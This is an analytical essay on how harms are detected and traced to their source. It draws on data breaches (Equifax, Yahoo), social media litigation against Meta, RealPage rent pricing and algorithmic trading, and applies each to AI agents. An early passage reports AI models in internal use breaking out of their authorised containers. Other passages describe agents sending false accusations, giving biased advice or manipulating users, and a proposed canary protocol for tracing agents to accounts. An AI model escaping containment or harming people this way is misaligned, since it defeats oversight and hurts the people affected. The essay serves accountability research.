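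The two lists are rarely independent. Developers often search their logs because a victim has complained, which puts the same case on both lists and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also falls when some incidents are more obvious than others, because victims and developers both tend to find the obvious ones. Suppose the true total is 200 cases, 100 of them obvious and 100 subtle. Victims notice 18% of the obvious cases and 2% of the subtle ones, while log searches find 40% and 10%. Victims then report 20 cases and log searches find 50, as before, but about seven cases overlap and the estimate is about 135. The estimate will be too high if victims mostly notice harm by agents whose logs nobody keeps, because few cases will then overlap.

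Anthropic's first search found three break-ins, and its second found four, including the same three. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that none remain undiscovered. That estimate may be too low, because both searches covered the same company's transcripts and relied on AI to read them. Both could have missed a break-in that left no transcript, or one whose transcript led the reviewer to conclude that nothing real had happened.

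Combining two incident databases would fail for a similar reason. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents and the press covers 50. If one database records 40 of those 50, another records 30, and 24 are in both, the formula gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. It correctly estimates how many incidents reached the press but misses the other 950.

A better pair of lists would come from people who find incidents in different ways. For the wikis, volunteers could list the sites they found on the open web, and OpenAI could list the sites in its logs, provided it searched them without using the volunteers' list. For break-ins, the security teams of possible targets could compile one list and developers could compile the other.

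Outsiders have asked developers for their side of such a comparison. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, according to a follow-up letter from Casar's office (2026).

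## Tracing harm to its source: evidence from data breaches

A victim of identity theft usually finds an unfamiliar debt or a drained account and cannot tell where the thief got their personal details. Several companies may have held the same Social Security number, and more than one may have lost it. Data breaches have posed this problem for more than twenty years, long enough for researchers to measure how laws, lawsuits and markets address it.

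### How companies discover breaches

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, publishes yearly figures on the break-ins it investigates. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them, up from 11 in 2024. The victim organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases. An outside organisation told it in 34%, and the attackers did in the other 14%, often because they wanted a ransom.

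Companies detect intruders much faster than they used to. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* puts the median time to detection in 2015 at 146 days. But Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody has detected, and some last far longer than the current overall median. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as IT staff. Intrusions using the stealthy program BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so by the time they found BRICKSTORM, they often could not work out how the intruders had got in. Anthropic usually keeps customers' data for even less time, at most 30 days.

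Companies learn of some break-ins from the intruder, since a ransomware gang has to contact its victim to get paid. They would learn of fewer break-ins by AI agents this way, because an agent that breaks in by mistake does not demand a ransom.

### Equifax and Yahoo

These figures measure how long companies take to learn of a breach. The people whose data was stolen find out later, sometimes much later.

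| Breach | Theft began | Company learned of it | Company told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 13 May 2017 | 29 July 2017 | 7 September 2017 |
| Yahoo, 2013 | August 2013 | November 2016 | 14 December 2016 |
| Yahoo, 2014 | December 2014 | Within days | 22 September 2016 |

Equifax is a credit bureau, which collects people's borrowing records and sells reports on them. In March 2017, the US government warned of a flaw in software that Equifax used. Equifax sent the warning to a staff mailing list, but the list was out of date and the people responsible for the fix never received the warning, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Attackers used the flaw to enter a website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They found unencrypted passwords there that opened 48 more databases, and they ran about 9,000 searches for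 personal data.

Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic, but an expired digital certificate let encrypted traffic through unchecked. The theft continued for about 76 days. On 29 July, an administrator doing routine checks found the problem and renewed the certificate, and signs of an intrusion appeared once inspection resumed. Complaints from defrauded consumers did not contribute to the discovery. Because the attackers had left the system logs intact, Equifax could reconstruct their searches and work out whose data they had taken. Equifax told the public 40 days after finding the breach.

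In July 2019, Equifax agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million over a data breach that affected about 147 million people, according to the FTC (2019), the main US consumer protection agency. Up to $425 million was for consumers, $175 million for states and territories, and $100 million for a federal penalty. Even the maximum comes to less than $5 per person. The regulators did not have to trace any particular fraud to Equifax, because they alleged that the company itself had failed to take reasonable steps to secure its network. A similar duty of care for operators of AI agents would let a regulator act without tracing every injury.

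Yahoo's 2013 breach came to light through the stolen data. In November 2016, law enforcement gave the company files that someone claimed were Yahoo user records. Outside experts examined them, and in December Yahoo announced that, more than three years earlier, a thief had taken data from over a billion accounts. It could not identify the intrusion. The following October, its new owner, Verizon, raised the figure to all three billion accounts, according to DW's *All 3 billion Yahoo users affected by 2013 hack* (2017). Yahoo, Verizon, security firms and law enforcement had worked on the case for months without finding its full extent. Reuters' *Yahoo says all three billion accounts hacked in 2013 data theft* (2017) notes that companies often do not store the network records that investigators need to follow a hacker. Equifax had enough of these records to list the people affected by its own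 breach within weeks.

The SEC (2018), the American securities regulator, found that Yahoo's security team knew within days of the 2014 breach that Russian hackers had stolen what the team called the company's "crown jewels", including usernames, birthdates and encrypted passwords. This information reached senior managers and the legal department, but for about 21 months Yahoo told investors only that breaches were a risk. It disclosed the theft while selling its main business to Verizon. Yahoo's successor paid a $35 million penalty, and the company also settled with shareholders for $80 million, according to Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement*. Longer logs would not have shortened the delay, because the people who could have ended it already knew about the theft.

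### Notification laws, investors and customers

In 2003, California began requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their data, and most other states followed over the next few years. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used identity-theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to compare the change in states that had adopted a law with the change in states that had not yet adopted one. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average.

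This method accounts for lasting differences between states and for trends that affect all of them, but it cannot rule out that something else changed in a state at about the time its law took effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft, because a notice may prompt people to report frauds they would otherwise have ignored, which would make the law look less effective than it is. The method will also underestimate the law's effect if a national company responds to one state's law by improving its security everywhere, since states without a law benefit too.

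A breach notice can help people even if they never learn the source of a fraud. Someone who hears that a company has lost their Social Security number can freeze their credit before a thief uses it. Notices are less useful for tracing a fraud to a particular breach, because people receive so many. Hyman, Walser-Jolly and colleagues, in *Using the Dark Web to Defend Data Breach Class Actions*, cite a 2025 survey of 1,040 people in which 80% had received at least one notice in the previous year and about 40% had received three to five. The new reporting laws require AI developers to report to officials, so victims are not guaranteed even a notice.

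Investors react to breaches, though the effect is usually small. Researchers estimate it by comparing a company's share price after the announcement with the price they would expect from the whole market's movement. In 2004, Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of an internet security breach being announced. A 2006 study of privacy breaches by Acquisti, Allan Friedman and Telang found a smaller fall, which grew over the next day and then ceased to be statistically significant.

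Most customers stay with a company after a data breach. In a survey the research organisation RAND published in 2016, only 11% of people who had received a breach notice said they had stopped dealing with the company. Consumers have even less power over a credit bureau, because lenders supply the records. Large customers and investors can do more. The US tax agency ended one of its contracts with Equifax, and Verizon took $350 million off the price it paid for Yahoo's business. But they acted only after the companies had disclosed the breaches, so market exit punished the companies without helping anyone detect the harm.

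### Why lawsuits over breaches struggle

To sue in an American federal court, a person must show a concrete injury and trace it to the defendant. In June 2021, the Supreme Court made it harder to show an injury when it decided *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* by five votes to four. TransUnion, another credit bureau, had put alerts on credit files that wrongly labelled people as potential terrorists. *How Close Is Close Enough* (Hua, 2026) explains that the Court divided the 8,185 people in the class according to whether TransUnion had sent the false alert to anyone else. The 1,853 people whose alerts had been sent could sue, because the Court compared their injury to defamation. The other 6,332 could not, because an error in a file that nobody else has seen does not resemble a harm that courts have traditionally recognised. JD Supra adds that under this ruling, a risk of future harm alone cannot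 support a claim for damages in federal court.

That is a problem for breach victims, because a thief may wait years before using a stolen number. Hua examined more than 570 lawsuits under privacy laws from the three years before the ruling and the three years after. Judges found a concrete injury in 63% of cases before and 57% after. If the cases were split evenly between the two periods, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. People with weak claims may also have stopped suing in federal court, which would hide part of the ruling's effect.

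Appeals courts disagree about when people whose data was stolen can sue. IAPP's *U.S. courts mixed on letting data breach suits go forward* reports that, three weeks before the TransUnion ruling, one court held that the risk of identity theft was enough for Equifax's victims to sue. In October 2025, a different appeals court was stricter in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance*, a case about three million driver's licence numbers. Two of the four plaintiffs said their numbers had appeared on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where criminals trade stolen data, and the court let them seek damages. It dismissed the other two, although *Fourth Circuit weighs in on standing in data breach class actions* (2025) notes that all four said they had spent time monitoring their credit and finances. A victim's right to sue may therefore depend on whether somebody has looked for the stolen data on the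 dark web.

The same distinction could matter for harm by AI agents. The man whose employer received the debt collector's email is in a similar position to the 1,853, because the agent sent false information about him to someone else. If the agent had only listed him wrongly as a debtor in a file that nobody else saw, he would be closer to the 6,332.

Even a victim with a clear injury must link it to one company. Hyman and colleagues, who defend companies in these cases, describe a strategy of "breaking the chain" by showing that earlier breaches had already exposed the same data. Suppose six companies have lost a woman's Social Security number, and a thief uses it to borrow money in her name. If each company is equally likely to be the source, the chance that any one of them was responsible is about 17%. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused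 the harm, so she would lose against all six. She would lose even if only two companies had lost her number, because the chance for each would be exactly half.

Better evidence can sometimes identify the source. A person who gives every company a different email address can tell which one leaked it by seeing which address gets junk mail. Banks can look for a shop where all the defrauded cards were used. Both methods need something that differs between possible sources, but a person's Social Security number is the same in every organization's records.

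### Connecting an agent's actions to an account

*Who Owns This Agent* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving agents a distinguishing mark of this kind. The protocol is for agents that send requests to a model hosted by another company, called the vendor, which is often the model's developer. The victim sees the agent's emails or network traffic, but these do not show which vendor or account is behind them. The vendor sees each request, the model's reply, the time and the customer's account, but not what the agent then does. Most victims would lack evidence like the stolen credentials that helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their records.

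Investigators can already trace individual cases by combining company records and using court orders. Chocron and colleagues object that this takes too long to keep up with large numbers of agents. Their alternative is to put a recognisable signal, called a canary, into something the agent will read. For the debt collector's email, the protocol would work like this:

1. The employer reports the email to an authorised body, such as the police or an email provider's abuse team. That body replies to the agent and includes a random reference code.
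2. It records when the agent read the reply, then sends the code and a narrow time window to each vendor that might host the model.
3. Each vendor searches the requests it received in that window for the code.
4. A vendor that finds the code identifies the account. It can warn or suspend the operator, or give the operator's details to investigators under legal process.

The vendor runs the search itself, so the police would not see unrelated customers' conversations. The narrow time window also keeps the search quick, because the vendor needs to check only the sessions active then.

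In tests with simulated conversations and hacking exercises, the search found every code that reached the model. But ordinary processing can lose a code before it reaches the model. Speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly, and some agents summarise a web page before the model reads it, which can leave the code out.

Chocron and colleagues therefore also tried signals based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Many callers are angry, so a single trait would not identify one session. Instead, the authority picks several traits at random from a longer list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them. If each trait occurred independently in 10% of ordinary sessions, the chance of finding at least four of five chosen traits in an unrelated session would be

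5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0005,

or about one in 2,000. The measured error rates were much higher. Many of the traits were common, and in the hacking exercises an ordinary session triggered an average of 6.3 of the 28 detectors. The results below are for five planted traits, with a match requiring three in conversations and four in the other settings.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
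|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

A large vendor may have many sessions active at once, so even an error rate of 1.5% can produce many false matches. If 10,000 conversations fell within the window, about 150 innocent ones would match along with the right one. With a stricter setting, Chocron and colleagues cut the error rate for conversations to 0.2%, which would still leave about 20 innocent matches. The search then found only 79% of the marked conversations. The researchers therefore treat the result as a ranked list for someone to review, not as proof.

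Repeating the test would shorten the list. If the authority marked three separate exchanges with the same agent, and the errors were independent, almost none of the 10,000 accounts would match all three times by chance, while the right one would do so about 90% of the time. But the errors might not be independent, because a company whose customers are often angry could keep matching for that reason.

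### Limits of the protocol

All the tests took place in a laboratory. The conversations were synthetic, and the error rate for hacking exercises came from only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method is less reliable against operators who try to defeat it, especially in conversations.

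The authority must also get its signal to the agent. It can reply to an agent that reads replies, but if the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next and leave the signal there. If the debt collector's agent sends one email and never checks for an answer, a new code will not reach it. The authority could instead use a distinctive passage that the agent had already read, if the victim still has the text and the vendor still has the log. Searching the log for the words of the agent's email might be simpler, since the log should also contain that email unless other software composed or changed it.

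If an operator runs both the agent and its model on its own hardware, no vendor has logs to search, and Chocron and colleagues exclude this case. Their method does cover freely downloadable models if the operator rents access to them from a hosting company. But it would not help if the customer's agreement lets the vendor keep no records. The vendor must also be willing to search honestly, even when the agent is its own. And an account may not identify the person using it, who may have opened it under a false name or stolen it.

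### Where agents are easier or harder to trace

Agents that use hosted models should be easier to trace than stolen data. Two thieves can use the same Social Security number without leaving any sign of where each got it, but each request to a hosted model belongs to a particular account. An investigator can also send a message to an agent that is still running, whereas nobody can add a marker to data a thief has already copied. Because few model families power the leading agents, an authority might need to ask only a few companies about most of those agents.

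Stolen data is in some ways easier to detect than harm from an AI agent. Thieves usually want to sell or use the data, so it may turn up where the police or a security firm can find it, as Yahoo's did. A false accusation that an agent emails to an employer might not appear anywhere else. A breached company can also often work out whom to notify. Equifax had names and addresses for the people in its files, but an agent's operator may have no list of the strangers the agent affected and may not know that it harmed any of them.

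The tracing protocol does not fill this gap, because it begins with a victim's report. The employer might report a strange email, but a man who never learned why he lost his job would have nothing to report.

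## Small harms to many people: evidence from social media

Parents, teachers and doctors could see that many teenagers were unhappy long before anyone could say how much social media contributed. Pediatricians warned about Facebook and depression in 2011, but no jury held a social media company liable for such harm until March 2026. Each teenager's distress had several possible causes, and the companies held much of the evidence that might have linked the cases.

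### Fifteen years from warning to verdict

In April 2011, the American Academy of Pediatrics published a report that warned of "Facebook depression" among young people who spend a lot of time on social media. The psychologist Jean Twenge reached a much wider audience in 2017 with an essay in *The Atlantic* that linked smartphones to a rise in teenage depression. She relied largely on national surveys, which showed that depression and smartphone ownership had risen at about the same time but could not establish that one had caused the other.

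Facebook (now Meta) could question its users directly. In a 2019 presentation, its researchers wrote that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The public learned of this in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* began the "Facebook Files", a series based on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a product manager who had left the company that May. She identified herself on television on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later.

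Facebook objected that the figure described only girls who already had body-image problems. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. The surveys also recorded what teenagers believed Instagram did to them, which is weaker evidence than comparing users with similar non-users. But state attorneys general thought the findings serious enough to open a nationwide investigation that autumn. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court, and more internal records soon became public, as Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023) reported.

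| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Pediatricians warn of "Facebook depression" | April 2011 | |
| Facebook's researchers report harm to girls' body image | 2019 | About 8 years |
| The *Wall Street Journal* publishes their findings | September 2021 | About 2 years |
| States announce an investigation | November 2021 | 2 months |
| 33 states sue Meta | October 2023 | 23 months |
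| Juries reach the first verdicts, in separate suits | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Meta settles with the states | August 2026 | 5 months |

Facebook could act on its researchers' findings in 2019, so detection in the strict sense came about two years before publication. The first verdicts came four and a half years after publication. There is no agreed figure for the lag from the start of the harm, because researchers still dispute when the harm began and whether social media caused it.

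Part of the delay was legal, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online companies from most claims over what their users post. Plaintiffs avoided this protection by suing over design features such as endless scrolling and constant notifications. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not automatically cover such claims, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026).

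### The trials of 2026

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. In August, a judge added $567 million and ordered changes to Meta's platforms, including a cap on the hours people under 17 can spend on them. Meta said it would appeal, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

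The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury held Meta responsible for 70% and Google, which owns YouTube, for the rest. The companies' lawyers had noted that her medical records described abuse at home and that her therapist never recorded social media as a factor. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

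*Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the federal courts had gathered 3,137 similar cases by August 2026. The first test case, from a Kentucky school district, never reached a jury because Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled it for $27 million. The court record did not disclose the terms, but they became public through Kentucky's open-records law, according to The Next Web's *Social media companies paid a school district more than its annual budget*. A private plaintiff could have kept the same settlement secret.

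The states' trial opened on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement. Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if competitors such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6am, which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

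The lawsuits also revealed much that Haugen's documents had not. Jurors in Los Angeles saw a Meta document with the argument that to succeed with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Filings in the federal litigation described a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. Fast Company South Africa reports that a Meta spokesman suggested the study had failed to rule out the effect of participants' expectations, an explanation some Meta staff had rejected.

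A second New Mexico case shows how a court can add up small wrongs. In September 2026, a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and counted 43,899,720 violations of state law. The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, or about $219 billion in total. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that the judge reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Hardly anyone would sue over a misleading privacy statement, and few users could prove how much it had harmed them. A penalty for each violation avoids both problems, but only if a state official learns of the deception and brings the case.

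### How reporters detect harm that victims cannot see

Investigative reporters can find harm that is small for each person if they have a source inside the company, data on many people, or a test that outsiders can run.

Haugen's documents were valuable because Facebook had already questioned many teenagers and added up their answers. In November 2025, Reuters also used internal documents to report that Meta had projected that 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods, and had estimated that its users saw 15 billion scam ads a day. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* lists this among the stories that won the pair a prize. Someone who recognised a scam ad could report it, but could not learn how many there were or how much Meta earned from them. Sources like Haugen are rare, partly because whistleblower law protects them only in some circumstances.

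Companies can cut off outsiders' access to data. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads from volunteers' browsers. Three years later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that reporters had used to see which posts were spreading. The states' settlement restores a little access. It creates a research foundation, and Meta says it will supply data from users who consent, according to CyberInsider. Those users may not be representative, since the most distressed teenagers might be the least likely to consent.

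Outsiders can test a platform without the company's permission. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* set up more than 100 automated TikTok accounts, assigned each one interests, and recorded which videos TikTok recommended. WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* describes how state investigators in New Mexico posed as children on Meta's platforms, then documented the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded. Tests like these can show what a platform puts in front of a child, but not how several years of exposure affect the child's mood.

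### Rents that tenants could not explain

Reporters had an easier task with RealPage, a Texas company whose YieldStar software recommends rents to landlords. Early in the pandemic, Kaylee Hutchinson, a tenant in Boston, learned that her rent was going up. She protested, but staff in her building insisted that the market rate was 6.5% higher than she was paying, although people were leaving the city. She then saw an empty flat in the same building advertised for less, and moved into it. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, she did not know that her landlord used RealPage.

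Vogell (2022) worked with two data analysts on *Rent Going Up?*, ProPublica's October investigation of RealPage's pricing software. The software drew on private information about what competing landlords charged. The Real Deal's *RealPage algorithm could be driving up rents* (2022) reported that, according to former employees, landlords accepted as many as 90% of its suggestions. In one Seattle neighbourhood, ten property managers ran 70% of the apartments and all ten used the software, which no tenant could have worked out from a lease.

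The investigation identified a way landlords could coordinate but did not measure how much rents had risen as a result. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms cost tenants in affected apartments an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion nationwide in 2023. Few tenants could justify hiring an antitrust lawyer on their own over a loss of $840 a year.

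Tenants filed a class action within days of the story, which had identified whom they could sue. The Justice Department and several states sued in 2024, about 22 months after publication. On 24 November 2025, 15 months after that, the department and RealPage proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential current data, redesign features that limited price cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. It would pay no penalty and admit no wrongdoing, according to Real Estate News (2025). One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". Landlords in the tenants' case had by then agreed to pay more than $140 million. RealPage itself risked little by waiting for the government to act, since the settlement mainly required it to change its product.

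The RealPage case took 37 months from publication to settlement, while Meta's settlement with the states took 59. Government lawyers had to establish how RealPage's software worked and whether its use was lawful, and they could do much of that with documents. They could not use documents to determine how a generation of teenagers would have felt without Instagram.

### Why the cause is still in dispute

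Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression in the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* that the evidence does not support this claim and that teenagers who are already troubled may use social media more. Both researchers can cite large studies to support their positions.

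Much of the argument is about small correlations. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same kind of data and found a considerably stronger link when they separated social media from television and other screens, and girls from boys. Most of these surveys rely on teenagers' own estimates of their screen time, and a 2021 review by Douglas Parry and colleagues found that such estimates match recorded use only moderately well.

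A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose social media lowers the well-being of one teenager in 20 by half a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the 31st percentile, and does nothing to the other 19. The average falls by only

0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 standard deviations.

An experiment would need about 25,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. Among 20 million teenagers, a million would still be noticeably worse off. The same average could also mean that all 20 million were worse off by an amount none of them would notice, and we can't tell which is true from the average alone.

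Experiments address the objection that unhappy people use social media more. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the group's well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments on social media and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed one-day breaks, when people may miss the app most, with breaks of several weeks, which helped more often. Participants know they have stopped using social media, so their expectations could influence all these results, as Meta suggested about its own study.

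These experiments share another weakness. A student who gives up Instagram while her classmates keep using it may miss their plans and conversations, so her experience is weak evidence of what would happen if the whole class gave it up. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) came closer to answering that question. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change at colleges that didn't have it yet. Facebook's arrival made mental health worse, by about 22% of the effect of losing a job, as estimated in earlier research. This is some of the best causal evidence, but it concerns college students using a website with none of Instagram's modern features.

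In May 2023, the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet call social media sufficiently safe for children. That December, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and did not find enough evidence to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. The two statements are compatible, because someone may reasonably want proof that Instagram is safe before letting a child use it, even if scientists don't have the evidence they would need to say that it causes depression.

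Courts asked narrower questions than either of them. In Los Angeles, jurors had to decide whether the platforms' design was a "substantial factor" in one woman's difficulties. In New Mexico, the central question was whether Meta had broken consumer protection law, which it could have done by misleading people about its research even if that research was wrong. Neither verdict settles the scientific dispute, and a company could lose many such cases without anyone learning how many teenagers it had harmed.

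### Why users stayed

The press covered Haugen's documents around the world, yet Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025. If people were having a bad experience, Mark Zuckerberg asked the jury in Los Angeles, "why would they keep using the product?" *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may keep using a platform because everyone else does, even if they would prefer that it did not exist.

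They tested this on more than 1,000 American college students. Each student stated how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks in three situations. In the first, everybody else carried on as before. In the second, the researchers would also ask the other participants at the student's university to deactivate, so the network would shrink. In the third, all participants at the university would deactivate together, and students could offer to pay for this as well as ask for money. The researchers told students that they might later receive a real offer at a randomly chosen price, so a student who exaggerated risked missing an offer they would have wanted to accept.

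| Average answer from current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others may leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

Compared with using TikTok along with everyone else for four weeks, the average user would be $24 better off if nobody had it and $55 worse off quitting alone. Staying is therefore the better choice for each student, although the average student would prefer that nobody used it. People who did not use TikTok were willing to pay even more to have it switched off. Counting departing customers would miss this dissatisfaction, and so would a standard survey of what users are willing to pay for the app.

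The result is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, but it depends on the question. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off without the platform on campus for a month, judging by whether they would have paid to switch it off. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. Only 5% said the same of a maps app, which has no social side. Among users who wanted a platform gone, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying. All the participants were adults at college, so the sums they named may not apply to 14-year-olds.

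Advertisers could have left more easily than users, and Facebook's revenue comes from them. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies joined the Stop Hate for Profit boycott over hate speech on Facebook. Facebook's share price fell by 8% in one day when Unilever and others withdrew. But its revenue in the three months from July was 22% higher than a year earlier. It had millions of advertisers, and the hundred largest accounted for about 6% of its sales. If all hundred had stopped for a month, Facebook would have lost about 0.5% of a year's revenue.

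A boycott did more damage to Twitter, which depended more on large brands. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, many of them stopped advertising there, and he said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The company, by then called X, sued a trade association of advertisers in August 2024, and the association closed its programme on harmful content within days. The threat of a lawsuit may make advertisers slower to organise another boycott.

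Investors barely reacted to the first verdicts. New Mexico's combined award of $942 million equals less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit. Meta's shares fell by about 0.5% when the market opened the next morning, then recovered most of the loss. Meta will pay the full $17.1 billion over ten years, which is still only about 3% of its 2025 profit per year.

### Agent harms with the same pattern

Most AI agents do not trap their users in this way, because people can switch assistants without losing touch with their friends. Agents could still trap people when they compete for something scarce. If other people's agents book every cheap flight and every place in a popular fitness class, someone who wishes nobody had an agent may need one too.

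Several harms that agents could do are as thinly spread as those of social media, and harder to notice.

| Harm | What one person sees | What would reveal the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly biased advice | A reasonable recommendation | The same request, repeated many times with one detail changed |
| Manipulation | A friendly, persuasive conversation | Conversations from many users, with a record of what they did next |
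| Spam | A few unwanted messages | Messages pooled from many inboxes |
| Small overcharges | A plausible price | Prices that many buyers received for the same item at the same time |

Biased advice suits the kind of test that reporters ran on TikTok. Suppose a shopping agent should choose equally often between two equally good brands, but picks the one that pays its operator 55% of the time. Someone who uses it for 20 purchases can expect the favoured brand 11 times instead of 10, and could not distinguish that from luck. A reporter can repeat the request far more often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias *b* at the usual standard of statistical significance, the reporter needs about

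*n* ≈ 2 / *b*²

runs, which is 800 for a bias of five percentage points and 20,000 for a bias of one. A newsroom could afford the first easily, and perhaps the second.

The operator may update the agent halfway through such a test, and its terms of service may forbid automated testing. An agent that tailors its advice may also treat a reporter's new account fairly but exploit a lonely or confused customer whose history it knows. Volunteers can help with most of these problems by using their own accounts. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published a study in which more than 400 people looked up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. Prices for the same item differed by as much as 23% between shoppers. Instacart ended its price tests later that month.

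Manipulation is the hardest of these harms to test, because the damage comes from what people do after the conversation. Reporters would need records from many users, and a comparison group to show that those users would otherwise have acted differently. They would then face the same scientific dispute as the one between Haidt and Odgers. Operators could run the comparison themselves by giving random groups of customers different versions of an agent, as internet companies routinely do to increase sales.

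People who receive spam from an AI agent usually weren't using the agent themselves, so they have no conversation with it to donate. Each recipient deletes a message or two, but an email provider can see thousands of similar messages at once, so a reporter might learn more from its security staff than from the recipients.

An insider could shorten all this work only if the company had measured the harm. Haugen could copy research on teenage girls because Facebook had paid people to do it. If an operator has never compared its agent's recommendations or checked what different customers pay, an insider has no such study to leak. The raw logs might contain the evidence, if the operator still has them.

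## Harm that happens in minutes: evidence from algorithmic trading

Computer programs place most orders on stock exchanges, and a faulty one can do a lot of damage before anyone works out what is wrong. In the two best-known failures, in 2010 and 2012, people noticed within minutes because prices collapsed or a firm lost large sums, but explaining what had happened took much longer. Investors have also paid two other costs for years at a time without being able to see them in their own trades. Researchers found both in records of quotes and orders.

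### The Flash Crash

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 because investors were worried about Greek government debt. Shortly after 2:40pm, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 600 points in five minutes, which left it nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. It regained most of the sudden loss within 20 minutes. In the meantime, some companies' shares had traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

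The SEC (2010) and the CFTC, which regulates futures trading, announced a review on the day of the crash, without anyone having to file a complaint. Their staff published preliminary findings twelve days later. The final report followed on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

Much of the investigation concerned the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. About 250 firms traded it between 2pm and 3pm, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, and one firm only sold between 2:32pm and 2:51pm. The final report described a mutual fund company that set out to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Every minute, its program tried to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

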